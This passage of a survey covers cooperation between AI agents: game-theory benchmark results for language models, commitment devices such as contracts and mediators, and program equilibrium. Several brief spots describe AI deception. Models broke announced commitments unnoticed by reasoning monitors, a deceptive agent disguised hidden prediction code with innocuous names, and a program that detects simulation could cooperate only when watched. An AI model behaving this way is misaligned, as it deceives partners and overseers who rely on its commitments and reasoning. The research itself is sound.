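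GPT-5.1 then rated the models' explanations in 20,428 cases of deviation. About half never mentioned the announcement. Only 16% described the choice as breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about it, for instance by noting that others might deviate too. The announcement was missing from 83% of GPT-5-mini's explanations, compared with 19% of Qwen3-235B's. A monitor that looks for deceptive intentions in a model's reasoning would miss most of these cases. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and some providers filter the reasoning they show, so omitting the announcement is weak evidence that a model was unaware of it.

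Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. That may be true in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish agent has an incentive to promise one thing and do another. The argument is less convincing for a Stag Hunt, because an agent that chooses its own announcement can pick one it wants to carry out, as most of Charness's senders did. Testing this would require letting the models write their own announcements, which Shi and colleagues leave for future work.

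### What models do without talking

To know whether talk helps, we first need to know how models behave without it. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a database of AI risks. In one, two defence ministers must each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up deployment. A model advised each side separately, without knowing who was advising the other. The table shows how often the two recommendations produced the highest total payoff when the same model advised both sides, and how this changed when different models advised them.

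| Game | Scenarios | Same model on both sides | Change with different models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | −13 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −7 |
| Coordination (two equally good options) | 180 | 80% | −8 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | +6 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 0 |

Overall, the models reached the best total in 61% of scenarios. In Battle of the Sexes they did so 47% of the time, no better than if each player had tossed a coin, which would produce a match half the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in this game, each choosing its own favourite, so mixing models helps. A message from one side should also be most useful in this game.

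Elsewhere, pairs of different models did worse, and the drop was largest for the most cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas when it advised both sides, but its rate fell by 44 points with other models. Grok 4.1 Fast reached only 2% with itself. A company that tests an agent only against copies of itself will overestimate how well it does with other models. None of the 15 models is newer than 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the individual scores.

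Cooperation also depended on how the researchers presented the game. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in nearly all the Prisoner's Dilemmas when they came with a story, but in none when the researchers showed only the payoffs. Even adding numbers to the stories made the models more selfish on average. An agent that cooperates when it reads about patients or weapons may therefore not cooperate when it reads a table of payoffs.

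### When news that the other side will yield causes a crash

Cobben and colleagues then tried five interventions on six of the models. Each was a short passage added to the scenario, in four wordings. In the table, "cooperate" means the action that leads to the best outcome for the two sides together. Without any intervention, the two recommendations formed an equilibrium 44% of the time, and the last column gives the change from that rate.

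| Intervention | What the added text told the model | Change in equilibrium outcomes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will cooperate | +8 |
| Contract | The other side has signed a binding agreement to cooperate | +10 |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you cooperate | −2 |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay if you don't cooperate | −2 |
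| Payments | The other side will pay you if you cooperate | −5 |

All five raised the share of scenarios with the best total, which started at 62%. The mediator raised it most, by 31 points, and contracts raised it least, by 3. But the mediator's added text told each model which action was best and said that an expert recommended it, so the result shows that models take advice, not that they would follow a mediator when they had a strong reason not to. Tests such as the CoopEval benchmark can examine that question.

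In Chicken, two of the interventions made crashes more common. Both sides went straight and crashed in 6% of scenarios without any added text, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

The payoffs explain why. In the Chicken version of the compute budget, where both agents have α = 1/2, suppose the design agent reads that the sales agent will hold back. It gets 4.5 by holding back too and 5 by taking everything, so it takes everything. The sales agent has read the same thing about the design agent and also takes everything, so each gets 1.5. Both responded sensibly to what they read, but neither was obliged to hold back. Contracts probably caused more crashes than messages because a binding agreement is easier to believe.

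The passages about mediators, penalties and payments instead gave the reader a direct reason to cooperate. A penalty for going straight makes swerving more attractive whatever the other driver does, but news that the other driver will swerve makes going straight more attractive.

The contract in these scenarios existed only in the text, which told each driver about the other's obligation but not its own. If both drivers had truly been bound to swerve, both would have swerved, so the crashes don't show that real contracts cause crashes. Anyone who sets up a contract between agents should check that each agent's instructions state what it must do as well as what it can expect from its partner.

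In a Stag Hunt, news that the other side will cooperate gives an agent the assurance it needs to cooperate too, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the same news does not change its best choice. A designer therefore can't safely use a standard notice that "your partner has agreed to cooperate" without knowing which game the agents are playing.

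## Binding promises: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent's commitment to cooperate has to be conditional on the other agent's, as Schelling and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) both point out. Four devices can make it conditional. Agents that meet repeatedly can base their cooperation on how their partner has behaved so far, and agents with public records can base it on how a new partner has treated others. A mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and a contract takes effect if both sign.

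*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in theory and in experiments with language models. The compute budget example, with two selfish agents and its original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how each one works.

### Repetition

Suppose the agents share a new budget every week, and after each week there is a probability δ of another one. Both follow a rule called grim trigger: hold back until somebody takes, then take in every later round. An agent that keeps to the rule gets 3 a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total on average. An agent that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

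3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and taking is worth 9. Selfish agents have no reason to call off the punishment, because taking is the best reply to a partner that takes, though an agent that cares about its partner may be less willing to punish.

Repetition can sustain restraint only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would take in that round. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning kept Regan's ruler Rex from punishing crimes. Two agents working on a project with a fixed end date have this problem.

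They also have to notice violations. If the sales agent detects taking with probability d each time, and never raises a false alarm, restraint holds if d is at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.8 this threshold is only 1/4, because a partner that detects one violation will punish permanently.

Grim trigger punishes mistakes harshly, since one accidental overrun lowers both agents' payoffs by 2 points in every later round. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, starts with restraint and then copies the partner's last action. It forgives a partner that resumes restraint, but this weakens the penalty for a violation. An agent that takes once and then holds back gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so δ has to be at least 2/3 for the violation to bring no gain.

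### Reputation

If agents change partners every round, the victim of a violation may never meet the violator again, so other agents have to do the punishing. This requires lasting identities and records that new partners can read. If every partner reads the record and punishes known violators, the threshold for δ is again 1/2.

If each new partner sees the record only with probability v, a violator that keeps taking gets 1 from partners that have seen its record and 5 from those that haven't. Restraint is worthwhile if δ × v is at least 1/2, so at δ = 0.8 the record must reach at least 62.5% of partners. This threshold is higher than the 1/4 for a regular partner because each stranger has to learn of the violation separately.

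A bare list of past actions can also mislead. If the design agent takes because its partner is a known violator, its own record looks like a violator's. A rule called Standing avoids this by treating every agent as good at first and marking it as bad only if it takes from a good partner. To apply the rule, an agent must know about its partner's past partners, their partners, and so on.

Reputation also fails to deter an agent that can change its identity after each broken promise, because each new identity starts with a clean record. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one operator runs many false identities.

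### Mediators

The adviser in GT-HarmBench could only recommend an action, but a mediator in the present sense acts for the agents that delegate to it. Suppose it announces in advance that it will hold back for both agents if both delegate, and take on behalf of a lone delegator. Delegating becomes a third option:

| | Sales agent restrains itself | Sales agent takes | Sales agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
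| Design agent restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Design agent takes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Design agent delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the sales agent acts for itself, the design agent does equally well by delegating or taking. If the sales agent delegates, the design agent gets 3 by delegating and 1 by taking. Delegating is therefore never worse than taking and sometimes better. But both agents taking is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

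Protecting a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator held back even when only one agent delegated, the sales agent could get 5 by taking while the design agent delegated, compared with 3 by delegating too. The sales agent would therefore take, and the design agent would have no reason to delegate.

A mediator needs control over the delegators' actions, but it doesn't have to detect violations or collect fines. The main danger is that the mediator has interests of its own. Sun and colleagues give the example of blockchains, where whoever puts users' transactions in order can see them first and insert a profitable trade just before or after. A mediator could also take a bribe to give one agent false information about another, and the victim might have no way to prove it. If the mediator relies on what the agents tell it, they may misreport too.

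### Contracts

A contract leaves the choice with the agents but changes their payoffs. Suppose both sign an agreement that whoever takes pays the other a fine of 3. If both take, the fines cancel out.

| | Sales agent restrains itself | Sales agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent restrains itself | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Design agent takes | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now each agent's best reply whatever the other does. Any fine above 2 is enough, as with the simple penalty considered at the start, and if the contract works nobody pays the fine.

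Someone must be able to establish who took and make them pay a fine. If only half of all violations are detected, the fine has to be more than 4. If only one in ten is detected, it has to be more than 20, which an agent that never earns more than 5 a round may be unable to pay. The fine must also be something the payer dislikes losing.

Signing is an easy decision in this example because the contract gives each agent 3, whereas if either refuses, both take and get 1 each.

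### Why both sides have to agree

When two agents each offer the other a payment for restraint, without a joint agreement, they can fail to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this can happen even if everyone knows the payoffs, offers cost nothing to make, and courts enforce them perfectly. Their result contrasts with an argument associated with the economist Ronald Coase, which suggests that agents that can bargain freely and make binding offers should reach that outcome.

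Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 points for holding back. An agent that takes while the other holds back now gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as when both hold back, so both holding back is an equilibrium. But the design agent can do better by changing its offer before the game starts. It promises to return any payment it receives for holding back, which cancels the sales agent's offer, and to pay the sales agent slightly more than 1 for holding back. The design agent then takes. The sales agent gets 1 if it also takes and slightly more if it holds back, so it holds back, and the design agent ends up with almost 4.

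The sales agent can do the same. Jackson and Wilkie prove that a pair of definite offers can be stable only if each agent gets at least what it could secure if it alone made offers. In this game each agent could secure 4 that way, which makes 8 in total, but their combined payoff is never more than 6, so no pair of definite offers can sustain mutual restraint.

Small changes to the payoffs can reverse this result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that pays its partner 1 to hold back and then takes is left with 3. It would also get 3 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint can survive. Paying the partner and then taking is profitable when greed (T − R) is larger than fear (P − S), as in the compute budget example.

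A third party also helps, because with three or more players, one can commit to restraint by promising each of the others a large payment if it does not hold back. Another player who wanted to cancel that commitment would have to refund all the payments but would receive only one. The third player needs no stake in the game, so an escrow agent that holds deposits is enough. For games with only two players, Jackson and Wilkie suggest an agreement that rules out further offers.

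Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, study two other remedies. One lets each player vote to cancel all the promised payments before the game starts, so neither can impose an offer on the other. They think this veto is often unrealistic, because it lets players cancel binding contracts. The other remedy lets players promise payments only in small steps, and everyone must consent before they go on to the next step.

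In their example, a project is worth 10 to the first player and −3 to the second, and each gets 0 unless both take part. The first player promises the second 1 point at a time, payable if the project goes ahead. After six steps the project is worth 4 and 3, and both take part. If either departs from the plan along the way, they stop and abandon the project. The limit of 1 point per step matters because it keeps any single promise from being large enough to rule out this fallback. Geffner and colleagues prove that small steps can achieve the highest total payoff in nearly all finite games, provided the result is better for everyone than the original equilibrium. The players still have to settle on a plan, and they may disagree about how to divide the gain.

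### What the devices can sustain in theory

The theorem in Tewolde and colleagues covers all four devices. If some combination of actions is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, then each device has a subgame perfect equilibrium that achieves the better payoffs. "Subgame perfect" means the strategies are still an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so no player relies on a punishment that others wouldn't carry out. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough, and the reputation result also needs the full records that the Standing rule uses.

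The proofs follow the logic of grim trigger. With a mediator, each player proposes the right rule, votes only for that rule, and delegates only if it wins. Otherwise everyone plays the original equilibrium. The contract proof works the same way. However, the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as the one where everyone takes regardless. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents reach the good equilibrium.

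### How language models used the devices

Tewolde and colleagues tested six entrants: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. Every possible match-up ran three times, which gave more than 50,000 decisions in total. There were four dilemmas:

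- Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- Public Goods, in which three players each choose whether to put a point into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally.
- Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers name prices from 2 to 5. Both get the price if they match. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2.
- Trust, in which one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

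For repetition and reputation, the prompt stated an 80% chance of another round and showed what happened in the last three. The researchers ran 15 rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight to reflect the chance that they would not take place. By the formula above, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only a (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 chance of another round, so the agents had ample reason to cooperate.

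The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. A mediator proposal stated which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegators, and a contract proposal stated how much a player would receive or pay for each action. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it, which avoided the problem with one-sided offers.

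The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everybody does.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
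| Reputation, with past partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts had the best average mainly because of the Public Goods game. In the two-player games, they did about as well as mediators. Part of the difference came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator even when delegating was the best choice.

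The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common and the others rarer, as if users were switching to the better ones. Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no device, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, it removed the models that handled the device badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. A company that can choose capable agents for both sides may therefore get better results than the plain averages, though an agent that deals with strangers can't rely on this. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation.

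Reputation did worst because of how the models responded to the records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Showing them more of the history also reduced cooperation, although in theory this information helps them tell punishment from exploitation. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was higher when the chance of another round was 70% than when it was 80%, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Better record-keeping alone would probably not have helped these models.

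The order was very different in a Stag Hunt, where agents need only assurance. Reputation produced average scores of about 4.9 to 5.0 out of a possible 5. Repetition produced 4.8, mediators 4.7 and contracts 4.3, compared with 3.7 without a device. The two weakest models had trouble with contracts even in this easier game, so a simple record of past behavior may suit a Stag Hunt better than a contract with payments.

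Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude earned 56%. In the Public Goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, although this figure varied widely between runs. Sun and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the gain. Judging a contract therefore requires looking at each agent's payoff as well as the total.

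These results are better evidence of whether models can understand the devices than of how well the devices would work in practice. The games had a few clearly described actions, and the software carried out every mediator's move and every payment without error, so no agent could dispute a fine or leave without paying. Three runs per match-up are also too few to conclude much about any particular pair, and Gemini counts twice in the averages.

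### Enforcement by cryptography, and agents that can forget

Agents that share no court or owner need another way to enforce their agreements. Sun and colleagues discuss smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. Users can check that such a program has run correctly by demanding a cryptographic proof of each computation, but in 2023 this made a network the size of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) 10 to 20 times slower to run. Another method, which needs less computation, is to let the program run and penalise any cheating that is discovered. However, the penalty may be too small if a single violation is very profitable. One exploit of this kind caused a loss of $20 million.

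Neither method ensures that the information fed into the program is true. A smart contract could collect the fine for taking too much computing time, but it would still need an accurate meter.

Software can also commit to forgetting, which people can't do. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers an agent that must inspect information to know what it is worth, but no longer needs to pay once it has seen it. If the agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, the seller can check before revealing the information that the agent's program will delete it unless the sale goes through. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory access. Forgetting also has to be selective, since repetition and reputation stop working if agents can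 erase evidence of violations.

### Choosing a device

The choice among the four devices depends mostly on who can enforce an agreement, who can observe violations, and how often the agents meet. If one company owns both agents and controls the resource, a cap on each agent's share is simpler than any of them. Otherwise, the table is a starting point.

| Who can enforce? | Who can observe? | How often do the agents meet? | Device to try first | What to check |
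|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted party that can act for both agents | The mediator sees who has delegated | Once is enough | Mediator | It protects a lone delegator and has no stake in the outcome |
| A court, escrow agent or program that can collect fines | A third party can establish who took | Once is enough | Contract signed by both | The fine is large enough given the chance of detection, and no later offer can undo it |
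| Nobody outside the pair | Each agent sees what the other did | Often, with no known last round | Repetition | The chance of another round is above the threshold, and one mistake doesn't end cooperation |
| Nobody outside the group | New partners can read reliable records | Often, but with changing partners | Reputation | Agents can't change identity, and the models respond sensibly to a good record |
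| Nobody | Nobody | Once | None of the four | Neither agent depends on the other's restraint |

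## Agents that can read each other's programs

Suppose the design and sales agents meet only once, with no mediator, no court and no record of past conduct. None of the devices considered so far would help them. But if each agent acts through a program that can read the other's program before choosing, an agent can make its restraint depend directly on its partner's code.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

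In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a set of programs that no player would gain by replacing alone. His example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, adapted to the compute budget, is one line long:

*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, take.*

If both agents submit this program, both restrain themselves and get 3. If the design agent submits anything else, the sales agent's program takes, so the design agent gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. This assumes that neither can change its program after reading the other's. Two programs that always take are also an equilibrium, as in the original game.

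Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the arrangement is fragile. If one side adds a comment line, which doesn't change what the program does, the two texts no longer match and both programs take. The same happens if one side writes the rule in C++ and the other in Python. Companies that want their agents to cooperate this way have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

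A loose check of another program's code can be easier to exploit than a strict one. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

### What conditional commitments can sustain

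Commitments that depend on each other can also be contradictory. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A newspaper could apply this rule by accepting only advertisements that fix a price for every advertisement a rival might place.

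In their example of a commitment that works, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate. The lawyers only need to recognise each other's type, which is less demanding than requiring two programs to have identical text.

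Kalai and colleagues prove that in every two-player game with a finite number of actions, a single set of commitment devices can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets at least its min-max payoff. A player's min-max payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response. Both players can still play without a commitment. In the compute budget example, the min-max payoff is 1, because an agent whose partner takes can still get 1 by taking too.

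This range includes 3 each, 1 each and many lopsided deals. Oesterheld gives the example of one player cooperating all the time and the other only 60% of the time. In the compute budget, if the design agent always holds back and the sales agent does so 60% of the time, the design agent gets 1.8 on average and the sales agent gets 3.8. The design agent accepts this because the sales agent's program will take every time if the design agent submits any other program. The sales agent could hold back as little as one time in three, which would leave the design agent with 1 and give the sales agent about 4.3.

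Adding a destructive option widens the range of equilibria further. If the sales agent can freeze the budget, it can hold the design agent's payoff to −1. It is then also an equilibrium for the design agent to always hold back and get 0 while the sales agent takes everything and gets 5. The sales agent only needs a program that takes everything if the design agent's program always holds back, and freezes the budget otherwise. Carrying out the freeze would be against the sales agent's interest, but the program would do it automatically.

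The theorem therefore shows which deals could hold, but not which one the agents will reach. If the agents submit programs that enforce different deals, both programs may carry out their punishments.

Conditional commitments can also help agents share a prize they can't divide. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two players each get 2 if both fight. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give way, both get 0. No single outcome gives both more than 2, but the devices can run a lottery that neither player can bias. For example, each player can supply a random 0 or 1, with the first player winning if the numbers match, so that each gets 5 on average.

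### Restraint based on proof

A more robust program would respond to what its partner does instead of how its partner's code is written. Critch studies a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will restrain itself when the two are paired. If the program finds a proof, it restrains itself, and otherwise it takes.

When two such programs meet, both restrain themselves if they can search through long enough proofs. Each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail and both programs to take. Critch writes that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

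The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p itself. Here is how it applies to the two programs:

1. Let p be the statement that both programs restrain themselves when they meet.
2. Suppose p is provable. Each program then finds a proof that the other restrains itself, so each restrains itself, as its code requires. In that case p is true.
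3. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove step 2. So the system can prove that if p is provable, p is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove p. Both programs find the proof and restrain themselves.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. It applies to any two programs that restrain themselves when they find such a proof, even if they are written differently and have different limits, provided both limits are high enough.

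An agent would not gain by replacing this program with one that takes. If the system proves only true statements, the partner will find no proof of restraint and will take too, leaving the deviating agent with 1.

The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Oesterheld points out that the logic treats "restrain" and "take" as labels, so two programs would both take if each were written to take if it found a proof that the other would take, and to restrain itself otherwise.

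### Restraint based on simulation

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's program. The simplest version copies the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's move.

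When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program restrains itself without simulating the other. Each program further up the chain copies that choice, so both original programs restrain themselves. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the unconditional choice in place of the opening move.

Now suppose the design agent replaces its program with one that always takes. The sales agent's program restrains itself with probability ε and otherwise sees the design agent take and does the same. The design agent gets

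5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than 3 as long as ε is below 1/2.

A program that takes only some of the time is harder to deter. Suppose the design agent's program restrains itself with probability p. The sales agent's program then does so with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the design agent's average payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

At p = 1 the payoff is 3 and its slope is 1 − 3ε. The slope decreases as p rises, so if ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises up to p = 1 and full restraint is best. If ε is larger, the design agent gains by taking occasionally. At ε = 0.4, for example, it does best by taking one time in six.

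| ε | Payoff from always taking | Highest payoff any program can get | Average number of simulations in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 3 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 3.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.13 | 1 |

The third column covers every possible program, because the result depends only on how often the program restrains itself against Oesterheld's program. But this assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference would restrain itself in the simulation, take in the real game, and get 5.

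A smaller ε gives an exploiter less but requires more computing. The last column gives the average length of the chain when two of Oesterheld's programs meet, which is (1 − ε)/ε. In this example, ε = 0.1 seems reasonable. A program that always takes then gets 1.4 on average, and its partner gets 0.9, only slightly less than the 1 it would get by taking too.

Companies don't have to agree on one of these designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other, and that the pair is also an equilibrium.

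Both designs also restrain themselves against a program that always restrains itself, although taking would earn them 5 instead of 3. A company that owns both agents has no reason to mind, because together they earn 6 instead of 5. A selfish agent might mind, but Oesterheld points out that the owner of an apparent unconditional cooperator may, as part of a strategy, have chosen it at random from a set that also includes programs that check how their partner treats an unconditional cooperator.

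With three or more agents, simulation becomes harder. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For any ε below 1/2, that is more than one, so the process can continue forever. Simulating one partner chosen at random would avoid this, but a program that sees its partner take can't always tell whether the partner is exploiting someone or punishing a third agent.

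Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then look at several partners and several earlier steps, as in a repeated game. This can sustain any payoffs the game can produce that give every player more than its min-max payoff. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing program texts can.

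### Private information and new threats

The agents discussed so far know each other's payoffs. Agents with private information can also make its disclosure conditional, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. In their equilibria, players reveal what they know and carry out an agreed plan. If one player deviates, the others punish it without revealing their information to it.

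In the section on talk, the scheduling agent always reserved 50 hours when the design agent wanted 25 hours more than the job needed. The squared loss averaged about 833 for the scheduler and 1,458 for the design agent. Suppose the design agent's program can show the scheduler the job's log, which records the job's true length, and does so only if the scheduler's program is bound to reserve that length plus 12.5 hours. The reservation is then 12.5 hours from what each agent prefers, so each has a squared loss of about 156.

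Being able to show the log is essential. If the scheduler promised to add 12.5 hours to whatever length the design agent *reported*, the design agent would overstate every job by 12.5 hours. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers commitments without this kind of disclosure, where an equilibrium must also leave no player with a reason to misrepresent what it knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't have this restriction, so it allows every outcome that is efficient once all the information is known, provided each player's expected payoff is at least what the others could hold it down to.

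*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

The Chicken version of the compute budget, where both agents have α = 1/2, suggests how transparency could do harm. Committing first to taking helps an agent only if the other agent finds out in time, and a design agent that always simulates its partner will always find out. It then holds back and gets 2.5, instead of the 4.5 it would get if both held back. Leskelä points out that the target of a threat can decline to examine it, but an agent whose program examines everything doesn't have that protection.

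### What language models do with readable programs

Language models can now read and write such programs well enough for researchers to test the idea. The reading part of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* used 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The researchers ran every program to find the right answer.

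Some of the programs had revealing names, so the models were also tested on a version without comments or class names, and on one in which random strings replaced nearly every name. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% without the class names and 84.2% with the random strings, so it must have been largely following the programs' logic. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that involved chance.

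In the compute budget example, an error rate of about 12% would still leave an agent's partner better off restraining itself. Suppose the agent restrains itself whenever it predicts that its partner will, and its prediction is wrong with probability e whether the partner restrains itself or takes. The partner gets 1 + 4e on average if it takes and 3(1 − e) if it restrains itself, so restraint is better for it if e is below 2/7, or about 29%. At 12%, the partner gets 2.64 by restraining itself and 1.48 by taking.

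The models might do worse on programs written to mislead them. The benchmark also can't show whether a model can distinguish a program that cooperates only if its partner does from one that always cooperates, since both cooperate with a partner that always cooperates.

In the writing part, two agents running on Kimi-K2, an open model, wrote programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the compute budget. In each of ten stages, each agent described a strategy and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code during play, and each agent could read its partner's program from the previous stage before rewriting its own. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. They also used a game in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and lose 2 points each time the other player takes a coin of their colour.

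Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponent where it helped. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents. But the exploitation of cooperative agents was moderate, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program had no decoy, but it still predicted the opponent's move, using innocuous names such as "score_after". A reader who relied on the names could easily have missed the prediction.

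The programs read their opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and relied more on the history of play, often using variants of tit-for-tat. The cooperation in these experiments may therefore be due more to repeated play than to readable code.

The same problem affects a smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V3. Two agents independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, both cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the prompt suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback and recommended cooperating at first, so the programs could have reached these figures without recognising any similarity. A single round would be a better test.

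In further simulations, the more successful types of agent became more common. Agents that only maximised their score took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to its partner's program, then revise it using error messages and scores. The other side then did the same. In three small games, the agents quickly reached the best total score. In a task where two agents had to collect food together, performance was unstable and fell in later stages, so the researchers kept the best earlier version.

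The two agents shared the same goal in all of these tasks, so the results show that reading code can help with coordination but are weak evidence about trust. The finished programs also didn't read each other during play. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent that wrote the best reply to a program that always cooperates would defect.

### When the agent is a neural network

The programs in these experiments were short, but a language model that acts directly is much harder to read. Lin and colleagues describe two obstacles to giving one network another's weights as input. First, the number of weights is enormous, and a network able to take them all in would be larger and harder for its partner to read. Second, the weights are a poor description of behaviour. Reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour, and training from different starting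 points can produce networks with very different weights that behave alike.

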